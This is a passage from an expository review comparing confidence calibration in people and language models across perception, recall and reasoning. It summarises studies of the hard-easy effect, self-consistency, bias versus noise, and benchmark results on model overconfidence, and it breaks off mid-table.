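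In 1995 Baranski and Petrusic compared perception and knowledge directly, using judgements of location and general-knowledge questions. Each task had four levels of difficulty: easy, hard, impossible, and misleading or illusory. In their summary, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, which distributes a later version of the experiment, they report "very similar properties" in the two tasks at each level. They concluded that confidence in perception and confidence in knowledge do not have fundamentally different bases.

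In *Confidence in judgment*, Harvey (1997) described a continuing dispute in which one camp found only underconfidence in perception, while another found overconfidence and wanted a unified theory. Harvey judged that no single theory yet accounted for all the factors that influence confidence.

Perceptual tasks and quizzes use different materials, which complicates all these comparisons. Kvidera and Koutstaal (2008), in *Confidence and decision type under matched stimulus conditions*, created stimuli that could be used for either kind of decision. For example, a researcher could show drawings of two animals and ask either which drawing is larger or which animal is larger in life. In three experiments, the same people made both perceptual and conceptual decisions. Following Juslin and Olsson's distinction, Kvidera and Koutstaal predicted underconfidence in the perceptual decisions and overconfidence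 in the conceptual ones. They instead found significant overconfidence in the perceptual decisions and none in the conceptual ones.

This reversal shows that the usual contrast between seeing and knowing is not fixed. It doesn't show that people are generally overconfident about what they see, because two questions about the same picture can differ in difficulty, and both kinds of decision showed the hard-easy effect. People who were more overconfident in one kind of decision also tended to be more overconfident in the other, and Kvidera and Koutstaal take this as a sign that the two share much of the same process.

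### Confidence as agreement with oneself

Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, proposes a self-consistency model of that shared process. In this model, a person choosing between two answers considers the item several times in slightly different ways. Each attempt might bring up a different fact or association for a quiz question, or draw attention to a different feature of two irregular shapes. Each attempt favours one of the answers, and the person stops after a certain number of attempts or when several in a row agree. She then chooses the answer that most attempts favoured.

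Her confidence depends on how consistently the attempts favoured that answer. She can judge this without going through them again, from her sense of how much conflict, effort and time the process took. Koriat compares this to a statistician who draws a sample and asks whether another would give the same result. She is judging whether she would give the same answer again, though she believes she is judging whether it is true.

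Koriat measures this consistency as

self-consistency = 1 − √(p × q),

where p is the share of attempts that favoured the chosen answer and q is the share that favoured the other. If all seven attempts agree, the result is 1. A six-to-one split gives 0.65 and a four-to-three split gives 0.51.

The model also assumes that people with similar experience draw on much the same pool of considerations for a given item. Suppose 75% of that pool favours answer A and each person draws seven considerations, like the seven impressions of the lines. Then 93% of people will choose A and 7% will choose B. Of all people, 44.5% will draw at least six considerations in favour of A, but only about one in a thousand will draw that many in favour of B. Almost everyone who chooses B does so by a narrow margin and should therefore be less confident. People's confidence should thus rise with the popularity of their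 answer, even though they don't know what others chose.

To test whether people are more confident in the most common answer or the correct one, Koriat needed items that most people get wrong. He found such items in a preliminary study and included them in two perceptual tasks. In one, 39 students judged which of two line drawings was longer, and in the other, 41 students judged which of two shapes had the larger area. Each group judged its 40 pairs five times.

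On the shapes, average confidence was 73.6% for the majority answer and 68.2% for the minority answer. Students were more confident in the majority answer even when it was wrong, so the correlation between confidence and accuracy within each person averaged 0.30 on the pairs that most students got right and −0.34 on the pairs that most got wrong. Koriat found the same reversal with the line drawings and, earlier, with general-knowledge questions. Students also tended to repeat the answers in which they were most confident, as the model predicts.

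In a third experiment, 26 students could bet up to ten shekels on each answer about the shapes. On the misleading pairs, they bet more when they were wrong than when they were right.

The model can explain both underconfidence and overconfidence. The person who took seven impressions of the lines was underconfident because most of the impressions favoured the correct answer. If 75% of her impressions favour the wrong answer instead, she will still report about 76% confidence but be right only 7% of the time. Whether she is underconfident or overconfident on average across a test therefore depends on how many misleading items it contains, and this is true of both pictures and quiz questions.

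Koriat compared 36 pairs of shapes with 36 general-knowledge questions that produced similar levels of agreement among participants. People were overconfident by 15.9 points on the shapes and 12.4 points on the questions. This small difference may be due to difficulty, since they got 57.0% of the shapes right and 61.6% of the questions. If confidence changes by 0.4 points for each point of accuracy, as in the earlier example, the 4.6-point gap in accuracy would account for 2.8 of the 3.5 points of difference in overconfidence.

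When Koriat compared confidence with the percentage of people who chose the majority answer, the overconfidence disappeared, and participants were underconfident by 5.2 points on the shapes and 3.4 on the questions. This fits his explanation that people are overconfident largely because they mistake the consistency of an answer for its truth. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads consistently make one of two equal lines look longer.

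Koriat deliberately chose misleading pairs, so his figures don't show how overconfident people are about what they see in everyday life. Comparing the areas of irregular shapes also takes more than simple sensation, and Keren's theory allows for overconfidence in such tasks. But random noise can't explain why most people choose the same wrong shape. Perceptual tasks can also produce the shared errors that Juslin and Olsson associated with knowledge, so the distinction between random and shared errors doesn't match the one between perception and knowledge.

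### Separating bias from noise

Ratings also depend on how people use the scale. In his 2026 review, *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev notes that researchers have found many cases of both overconfidence and underconfidence in perception. He warns that a general habit of giving high or low ratings could explain many of them.

Lisi, Pabst and Wood (2025), in *Dissociating Confidence Bias and Confidence Noise in Perceptual and Knowledge-Based Decisions*, infer people's confidence from their next decision instead of asking them to rate it. A participant first chooses the patch with more dots in the perceptual task, or the country with the higher GDP per capita in the knowledge task. She then sees a new pair, knowing that the correct option is on the right if her first answer was correct and on the left if it was wrong. The more confident she is in her first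 answer, the more she should favour the right-hand option.

Their model treats each decision as a comparison between a noisy impression and a cut-off. The impression equals the true difference between the options plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The person chooses the right-hand option if the impression is above the cut-off, which in the second decision should be

θ₂ = √2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − 2c₁),

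where c₁ is her confidence in the first answer and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which statisticians use to calculate areas under a bell curve. At 50% confidence the cut-off is zero, so she favours neither side. At 84% it is about −σ, so she chooses the right-hand option unless the evidence against it is larger than a typical error.

People can depart from this ideal in two ways. One is bias, which means consistently overestimating or underestimating their own noise. In the simplest case, a person who thinks her noise is 1.5 times its real size will feel 75% confident when the evidence justifies 84%. The other is confidence noise, which means their estimate of their own reliability varies randomly from trial to trial. This variation makes confidence a poorer guide to which answers are right, even if confidence is neither too high nor too low on average.

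Lisi and colleagues reanalysed two earlier data sets and ran two new studies. In one new study, 21 people did the GDP task. In the other, 23 people did 250 trials each of the GDP and dot tasks, with the difficulty adjusted to each person's performance. People were more underconfident in the perceptual tasks, and their confidence was noisier in the knowledge tasks. Fourteen of the 23 also judged which of two foods had more calories, a task that seemed to combine features of the other two.

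This supports part of the traditional view. People were more underconfident about the dots than about the countries, but they showed little or no bias about the countries, so the study gives little support to the idea that people are overconfident about what they know. The size of the underconfidence is also uncertain, because people who don't fully use the rule about left and right will look underconfident even if they are not. That problem should affect both tasks, so the difference between them is more informative than either result alone. The samples are small. The new studies also include only one purely perceptual task and one purely factual one, so the difference could be specific to counting dots and comparing economies.

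### Recognition memory and eyewitnesses

In a recognition memory test, people see an item, as in a perceptual task, but have to compare it with something stored in memory. In 1981 the psychologist Endel Tulving had people study pictures and then pick which of two pictures they had studied. The new picture in each pair closely resembled either the studied picture beside it or another studied picture that was not on display. Rahnev reports that people were more accurate but less confident when the two pictures in the pair resembled each other, and that other researchers have replicated the result many times.

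Shared errors also affect confidence in recognition. Koriat cites experiments by William Brewer and Cristina Sampaio on memory for sentences, in which people were again more confident in the common answer than in the correct one when the two differed.

An eyewitness's confidence in other subjects might help a court interpret their confidence in what they saw. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, tested people on both general knowledge and memory of an event they had witnessed. Participants were overconfident in both, but more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones.

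Discrimination may differ more. In studies from 1996 and 1997, Timothy Perfect and Tara Hollins found a weaker correlation between confidence and accuracy for eyewitness questions than for general-knowledge questions. They attributed this to people's lack of insight into their memory for events. Other researchers have questioned whether correlations are suitable for this comparison. A witness in a real case may have to identify a stranger from a line-up and repeat the identification months later, so a court can't use these experiments to decide how much weight to give a particular witness's confidence.

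### What a test on machines must hold constant

To test whether a model's confidence differs between perception, recall and reasoning, a researcher needs tasks on which the model is about equally accurate. Lucky answers can distort this match, so the researcher can split the items as Klayman, Soll and colleagues did, using one half to set the difficulty and the other to measure confidence. The tasks should also have the same number of answer options, the same confidence scale and the same wording of the request. Then, if the model tends to rate everything highly, this will affect all the tasks in much the same way, and the comparison will still be useful.

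Two tests with equal accuracy aren't necessarily comparable if one contains more misleading items. A model can score 70% on one test because it is unreliable on every item, and 70% on another because it consistently gets 70% of the items right and the rest wrong. Asking each question several times can distinguish these cases, since random errors will vary and systematic ones will recur. Researchers can also draw items at random from a defined population, such as all the birds in a field guide, which is the remedy used for misleading quiz questions.

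Comparisons between tasks should also control how much a model reasons before answering. In Baranski and Petrusic's first experiment, the group with a deadline was much less accurate than the group without one, but the two groups did not differ significantly in confidence. Written reasoning could similarly change a model's accuracy without an equal change in its confidence. If a model reasons at length about logic problems but names the bird in a picture immediately, the researcher can't tell whether a difference between the results comes from the kind of task or the amount of reasoning. The researcher should either allow the same amount of reasoning on both tasks or vary it separately within each.

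Finally, the comparison needs more than one task of each kind. Rahnev cites more than 50 studies in which people were more confident in one perceptual condition than in another but no more accurate. In one of them, people judged which of two overlaid striped patterns had the stronger contrast. They were more confident when both patterns had high contrast, but no more accurate. If two versions of the same visual task can produce different confidence at equal accuracy, then a difference between one picture test and one reasoning test can't be attributed to perception and reasoning in general.

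## Do language models show the same effect of difficulty?

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 or 2025 in a 2026 study. Five were reasoning models, which companies train to write long reasoning before they answer, and six were ordinary chat models. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and got 79% right. Weighting the published averages for each set of questions by its size gives lower figures, about 81% and 72%, but the same gap of 9 points.

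Overconfidence varied widely across the six question sets. The table shows averages over the eleven models for the four sets in which the models chose between fixed options.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a passage | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
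| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 points |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets, SciQ and SAT-EN, except for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was overconfident on both. SciQ mainly tests recalled facts, while SAT-EN tests inference from a passage. The models were very overconfident on the logic puzzles, which also require inference. Michael and colleagues asked for confidence in the same way on all three sets, so the pattern suggests an effect of difficulty rather than of the kind of task. But the easy sets leave little room for overconfidence, since a model that gets 96% right can overstate its accuracy by at most 4 points.

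The logic puzzles give a sharper test because the same puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models got at least 95% of them right, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right, but their confidence still averaged 78%, so they were overconfident by 41 points. Accuracy differed by 59 points between the two groups, and confidence by only 16. The kind of task can't explain the difference in overconfidence, since all the models had the same puzzles. But the four successful models' confidence may match their accuracy better for reasons other than difficulty. The comparison also rests on only 86 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only those for which every model gave a usable answer.

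Difficulty doesn't explain everything in the table. All eleven models were less confident on the reading questions than on the science trivia, even though four of them got more of the reading questions right. The overconfidence on BoolQ, at 82% correct, is also surprising if we expect models to switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 75%, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers did. But on BoolQ the models gave a single probability for their answer, while on the other three sets they gave one for every option, so the difference may come from the form of the question.

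Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence on HaluEval, averaging 17 points, but this score measures how readily a model accepts a supplied answer, not how well it judges its own. The model received a passage, a question and an answer, and only had to state the probability that the answer was right. About half of the answers were deliberately false. Michael and colleagues used the share of true answers, 52%, as the "accuracy" of every model, and subtracted it from the model's average stated probability to get the overconfidence score. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answers an average probability of 96%, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 54%. A model that rated every answer at 52% would have a perfect score even if it couldn't tell true answers from false ones.

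The prompt's wording may also have raised the ratings. It described each supplied answer as the model's own "old answer", and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* shows that models rate an answer more highly when the conversation presents it as theirs.

### Guessing an age at death

Question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which every question has the same form. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, depending on the question. For a man who has lived to at least 25, a model might guess 78 and give a 35% chance that the guess is within five years.

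There is no real person whose death would settle the matter. Michael and colleagues instead calculate the chance that the guess is right from US Social Security life tables, which list the probability of dying at each age. For a guess k and a margin r, the chance is

P(k, r) = Σ S_i × q_i, added up over every age i from k − r to k + r,

where S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it.

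Suppose a woman has reached 90 and the model guesses that she will die at 91, give or take a year. Among women who reach each age, 20% die at 90, 25% at 91 and 30% at 92. Her chance of dying is therefore 20% at 90, 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% at 91, and 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 18% at 92. The guess has a 58% chance of being right, so a model that reports 70% is overconfident by 12 points.

The tables also show the best possible guess for each question, and a question is harder when that guess is less likely to be right. Over the whole test, the best guesses would be right 56.8% of the time, and the models came close, at 48% to 55%. Because the models were almost equally accurate, the large differences in their calibration came from their confidence.

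On the hardest questions, where the margin was narrowest, the models reported 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. On the easiest, where the margin was widest, they reported 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points. Confidence rose by 0.56 points for each point of accuracy, compared with 0.37 for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained volunteers and 0.67 for the students who answered Trivial Pursuit questions.

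Reasoning models did much better than chat models:

| Models | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Slope of overconfidence against difficulty | Correlation of confidence with true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.168 | 0.94 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.732 | 0.48 |

These slopes are positive because they are measured against difficulty instead of accuracy. A slope of 0 is still ideal, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and barely changed with the margin. DeepSeek-R1 was at the other extreme, with a slope of 0.053.

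The advantage of the reasoning models may come partly from memory. The life tables are public, and a model that has learned them can recall the probability instead of estimating it. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every model's written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence that the model had recalled specific table values in over 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. Keeping only the responses with no such evidence raised the slope for o3 from 0.19 to 0.41, but left only 36 of its responses.

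Memory isn't the whole explanation. The two other reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, almost never showed strong evidence of having used the tables, and their slopes were 0.18 and 0.33. Three chat models that also rarely showed such evidence, Claude Haiku 3, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had slopes from 0.60 to 1.00. The two types do overlap, though, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues classed as a chat model, had a slope of 0.19.

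### What is left of the parallel with people

Michael and colleagues conclude that models share the hard-easy effect with people. They attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, as Erev and colleagues did for people. But Merkle proved that nearly any judge will show the effect, so finding it in both models and people doesn't mean that their confidence works in the same way. On trivia and logic puzzles, either group could show the effect because they judge themselves well but imprecisely, or because they report much the same confidence whatever the question.

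The most damaging part of the argument does not apply to LifeEval. Merkle's perfect judge shows the effect only because the number of right answers varies by chance. LifeEval measures the accuracy of a guess as a calculated probability, so chance plays no part and a perfect judge would have a slope of exactly zero. It also takes difficulty from the life tables rather than from the model's own score, so the same number is not used twice.

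LifeEval's design rules out two more explanations that could excuse people's errors. It covers ages and margins systematically, so it has no misleading questions. It also states the margin that makes each question easy or hard, whereas people comparing two cities had no such sign of difficulty. The ends of the scale still matter a little. If the models' slips were about as large as people's, roughly 14 points, cutting them off at 0 and 100% would account for only 2 or 3 points of error at either extreme. Most of the effect therefore looks like a real failure to adjust confidence to difficulty, and the evidence for it is cleaner than in most experiments on people.

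It may not be a failure of self-knowledge. A model could work out the right confidence in LifeEval from how widely Americans' ages at death vary, without considering its own abilities. A trivia question, by contrast, has a settled answer, so the only uncertainty is whether the model knows it. In this respect LifeEval is more like the football predictions than a test of recall or reasoning. Michael and colleagues also gave it only to models, so we can't tell from their results whether people would show a steeper or shallower slope on the same questions.

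### Are models less sensitive to difficulty than people?

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, emphasise a difference between models and people. They tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. One of their methods copied a 2008 experiment on people by the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy. The model answered ten questions at a time without explaining its answers and estimated how many it had got right.

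GPT-4o got 39% of the expert chemistry questions right and estimated 69%. On high-school biology it got 95% right and estimated nearly 100%. In a straight-line fit across all nine combinations of subject and level, its confidence rose by 0.51 points for each point of accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe the other two models' confidence as varying even less, as if they relied on a standard level. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, got 24% of the expert physics questions right, with a calibration error of 65 points.

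Michael and colleagues stress that language models resemble people, and Xu and colleagues stress that they differ, but both found that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, which is all that the hard-easy effect requires. They disagree about easy questions, where Michael and colleagues found underconfidence and Xu and colleagues, using the quiz method, did not. Both teams tested GPT-4o, possibly in different versions. In Xu and colleagues' study, it got about 95% of the biology questions right and was overconfident by 2 to 5 points. In Michael and colleagues' study, it got 97% of the science trivia right and was underconfident by 5 points.

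Differences in how the studies asked for confidence probably explain much of this. Xu and colleagues asked for one whole number out of ten, so a model with an expected accuracy of 95% will naturally answer ten. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability on every option, which makes a model more likely to give the wrong options some probability. They also asked for written reasoning before the answer. Whether models look underconfident on easy questions therefore depends on the method, but their confidence responds only weakly to difficulty under both methods.

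The claim that people respond more strongly to difficulty than models do is less secure. Xu and colleagues couldn't obtain the questions from the 2008 experiment, so they compared models on one test with people on another. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on the same kind of question, using program-generated yes-or-no reasoning problems that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. People got 66% right and reported 70% confidence. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate but far more overconfident. The five models reported similar confidence despite large differences in accuracy, so their overconfidence ranged from 20 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5.

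People also used more of the scale. They rated about a third of their answers as no better than a coin toss, and were right on 54% of these. When they were certain, they were right 81% of the time. GPT-4o's confidence stayed in a much narrower range, and a 10-point drop in its confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. This supports the view that models' confidence varied too little with accuracy, at least in the models of that period. People and models were also unsure about different questions. The correlation between their average confidence on each question was only 0.08.

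### Asking for confidence without an answer

Xu and colleagues tried to make a model's confidence more sensitive to difficulty by asking for it separately from the answers. In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly. It answers them in a separate prompt.

The method produced a lower average ECE across the nine sets of questions than the usual request for an answer and a confidence together. The average error fell from 23 to 13 points for GPT-4o, from 33 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 27 to 15 for Llama 3 70B. The largest improvements came on expert questions. On expert physics, Claude 3 Sonnet's error was 65 points with the quiz method and 17 with this one.

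The method made GPT-4o's confidence more responsive to accuracy. On the same nine sets, its confidence rose by 0.78 points for each point of accuracy, up from 0.51 with the quiz method. For Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, the method mainly lowered confidence everywhere, which helps on hard questions but hurts on easy ones. On college biology, which both models found easy, the error rose from 5 to 17 points for Llama and from 8 to 17 for Claude. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can cause underconfidence on easy tasks.

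It can do so on hard tasks as well. GPT-4o got 36% of 100 difficult factual questions from a set called SimpleQA right and, without answering, estimated 25%. When it gave an answer and a confidence together, it got 31% right and reported 87%. The same model on the same questions was thus underconfident by 11 points or overconfident by 56, depending on how the researchers asked. (Xu and colleagues give an ECE of 6 points for the answer-free result, which can't be correct if the averages are, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.)

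Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging how hard the question is. If that were generally true, confidence should be better calibrated before answering than afterwards. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found the opposite. Kale asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for their confidence before and after answering each of a set of factual, logical and mathematical questions. Calibration error was lower after answering in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and subject, the same in one and higher in one. GPT-5.4's error on logic questions, for instance, fell from 0.38 to 0.29.

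The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Xu and colleagues asked models for an estimated total score out of ten and compared it with the confidence they gave alongside their answers. Kale asked about one question at a time and collected the later rating in a separate step, when the model could consider its finished answer. The benefit that Xu and colleagues found may come from asking for a total. People are also usually less overconfident about their total score than about each answer, as Gigerenzer and his colleagues predicted. We can't tell from Kale's questions whether either method makes confidence more sensitive to difficulty, because Kale chose them so that every model got between 35% and 65% right.

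Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that confidence can change even when difficulty doesn't. They asked each model to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and to estimate that person's score. The models estimated high scores for experts and low scores for laymen, but the accuracy of their answers barely changed with the role.

### Later tests

Several studies have since found a similar pattern without using LifeEval. The closest to a replication is *Beyond Confidence* (2026), in which twelve models attempted a standard and a hard set of tasks. One measure estimated each model's chance of success from how much effort the model predicted a task would take. For all twelve, the estimate minus accuracy was higher on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, by an average of 13 points. Predicted effort isn't the same as stated confidence, so this supports the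 general pattern more than the exact claim.

Differences between models can also produce the effect. In *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), six models answered multiple-choice questions about code in 37 programming languages. The weaker models were overconfident, while the stronger ones were well calibrated or underconfident. The title refers to the finding that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. But we would expect the same pattern among the models if all six reported similar confidence and differed mainly in accuracy, as the models in the logic puzzles did.

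Models seem to detect some kinds of difficulty more easily than others. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics exam rated the very hardest tasks as hard, but their ratings of the remaining tasks had little relation to how often they succeeded.

A set of unanswerable questions produced an apparent exception to the hard-easy effect. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 200 multiple-choice questions. A quarter asked for facts a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. These should have produced the greatest overconfidence, but the best-calibrated models were underconfident on them. They reported 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly from four options, but were right more often. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident on spatial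 puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, was slightly underconfident here. There were only 50 such questions, and some wrong options may have been easy to rule out. Still, the result suggests that a model can lower its confidence sharply when the wording makes it obvious that it doesn't know the answer.

*ConfidenceBench* also shows how much models differ in their general confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, whether it found them easy or hard. Low general confidence can therefore hide the crossover from overconfidence to underconfidence, as it did among Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experts, who crossed over at a lower accuracy than other people.

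All these tests depend on deciding which questions are hard, but human judgement is a poor guide to what is hard for a model. Xu and colleagues' models sometimes did better on college questions than on high-school ones in the same subject. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared human-based difficulty ratings with the share of eight models that got each problem wrong. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.54.

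Bao and colleagues also found that when they reworded a problem without changing its meaning, a model's answers varied more on problems that other models tended to get wrong, with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.53. This held even among problems the model had originally solved. The variation in a model's answers can therefore reflect difficulty even when its confidence ratings stay flat.

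## Is a text model's confidence more accurate on recalled facts than on reasoning?

A model may be more overconfident about logic puzzles than about trivia just because it finds the puzzles harder. One way to address this is to measure how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within each kind of question. Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, did this for 33 models in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026).

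He used MMLU, a standard set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. He sorted 56 of the subjects into six groups and drew 250 questions from each group. Each model gave an answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100, in a fixed format and without being asked to reason first. The table shows the average Type-2 AUROC for each group and the number of models that did best or worst on that group.

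| Group of subjects | Mean Type-2 AUROC | Best group for | Worst group for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 models | 0 models |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Confidence was a slightly better guide on factual recall than on formal reasoning, but the evidence for this difference is weak. Its p-value is 0.035 taken alone, but it is one of fifteen pairwise comparisons among six groups. Even if no differences were real, at least one of fifteen independent comparisons would reach the usual 5% threshold more than half the time. After the Holm correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of comparisons, the p-value is 0.32. Only the applied group is reliably ahead of other groups, though not of factual recall.

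The pattern also varies by model. In Cacioli's results, confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better on factual recall for 20 models and better on formal reasoning for 12, and one model had the same score on both. All five OpenAI models and all four Qwen models did better on factual recall, while six of the eight Claude models did better on formal reasoning.

Any one model's scores are too noisy to support strong conclusions. The median number of errors for a model in one group was only 20, and AUROC compares those few errors with the right answers. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random and calculated a model's six scores from each half, the median correlation between the two sets was only 0.16. GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 on formal reasoning, but the 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 0.63, so its confidence may have been anything from useless to moderately informative.

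Difficulty doesn't explain the order of the groups in any simple way. AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, but the models were least accurate on the applied questions, at 83%, and their confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones there. Cacioli suggests that questions on law, medicine or accounting tend to depend on specific knowledge, so a model may have a clearer internal sign of whether it knows the answer, while on formal questions plausible steps can lead to a wrong answer. He presents this as a hypothesis, since he didn't examine the models' internal states.

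The group labels should also be treated with caution. Scores on subjects in the same group were no more closely related than scores on subjects in different groups, with an average correlation of 0.17 in both cases. This suggests that factual recall is not a single ability, because if it were, a model whose confidence was informative in one factual subject would tend to have informative confidence in the others. Applied questions also mix recall with reasoning, since a model may have to remember a legal rule and then apply it to a case. Since the prompt asked for an immediate answer, many models probably attempted the formal questions without any written reasoning.

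AUROC doesn't measure overconfidence, and a higher score doesn't always mean better self-judgement, as two pairs of models in the Atlas show. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.77, and its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.57. The older model gave 321 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 70, and the newer one got 83% of those questions right. On the ones it still got wrong, its confidence was only about 3 points lower than the older model's. Most of the gain came from making fewer confident mistakes.

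Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 improved in a different way, by becoming less confident in the mistakes it still made. It scored 0.80, up from 0.71 for Opus 4.1. It corrected only 35% of the older model's 80 confident mistakes, but its average confidence on the rest fell from 89 to 81.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

A model can also show confidence by choosing to keep an answer. For *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), Cacioli wrote 524 questions based on psychology experiments, including tasks such as working out rules for invented words or comparing quantities. After most answers, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it was right.

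*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) gives corrected results for 20 models on 452 of these questions, all with two options. It leaves out the rest because the automatic grader had marked many correct answers wrong. Fifteen models withdrew wrong answers measurably more often than right ones. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew all six of its wrong answers, but it also withdrew 95% of its right ones, keeping only 24. Six errors are too few to tell whether its withdrawals were related to accuracy.

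These results did not predict how well a model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on MMLU. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between the two scores was zero. DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers on the battery, had an almost identical score. Three Gemma 3 models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, but their stated confidence was close to useless, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.57.

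The two tests differed in both their questions and how the models expressed confidence, so either difference could explain the mismatch. The battery results also depend a good deal on chance. Cacioli sorted the models into those whose choices tracked accuracy, those whose choices failed as a signal, and those with too little evidence to tell. When he repeated the sorting with half the questions, only six of the 20 models reliably landed in the same category.

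### Differences within recall

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-assessment in language models, describes the efficiency of a model's confidence as "domain-specific". It cites an early version of another study by Cacioli, who has since withdrawn that version's estimates of the ratio of meta-d′ to d′.

Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that the method failed because the ratio works only for two-choice tasks, and he had asked open questions, such as those in a trivia quiz. To apply it to these questions, he had calculated both quantities from the same table of confidence and correctness, which kept the ratio close to 1 whatever the model's confidence was like.

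The revised version replaces the ratio with a measure from information theory:

metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before we see the confidence, and I is how much the confidence reduces that uncertainty. I/H is 0 if the confidence removes none of the uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it. Cacioli calculated this ratio for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the probabilities the models gave to their answers rather than their stated confidence.

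The subject still made a difference. On questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, all four models scored lowest on science and technology. Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.08 there and 0.28 on popular culture. These are all factual questions, so the study supports only a narrower form of the survey's claim, that the usefulness of confidence varies between subjects within recall. It doesn't compare recall with reasoning. Its scores are also provisional, because human graders found that 18% of the answers the corrected automatic grader still marked wrong were right.

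A model's calibration may depend more on how familiar the facts are than on their subject. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) had native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, write 201 questions about local events reported in the Marathi press. When GPT-5.4 gave its confidence before answering ordinary trivia questions in English, its calibration error was 0.20. The error was 0.21 on the same questions translated into Marathi, but 0.42 on the local questions, where the model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rose from 0.12 on the translated questions to 0.38 on the local ones. Kale doesn't report accuracy, and the local questions were probably harder, so difficulty may explain much of the increase. Either way, the average calibration error on recall depends on how obscure the facts are.

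### Calibration at similar accuracy

Kale also compared recall with reasoning directly, using 750 trivia questions, 500 maths problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. Both models rated their confidence before and after writing out their reasoning and answer.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
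| GPT-5.4 | Maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

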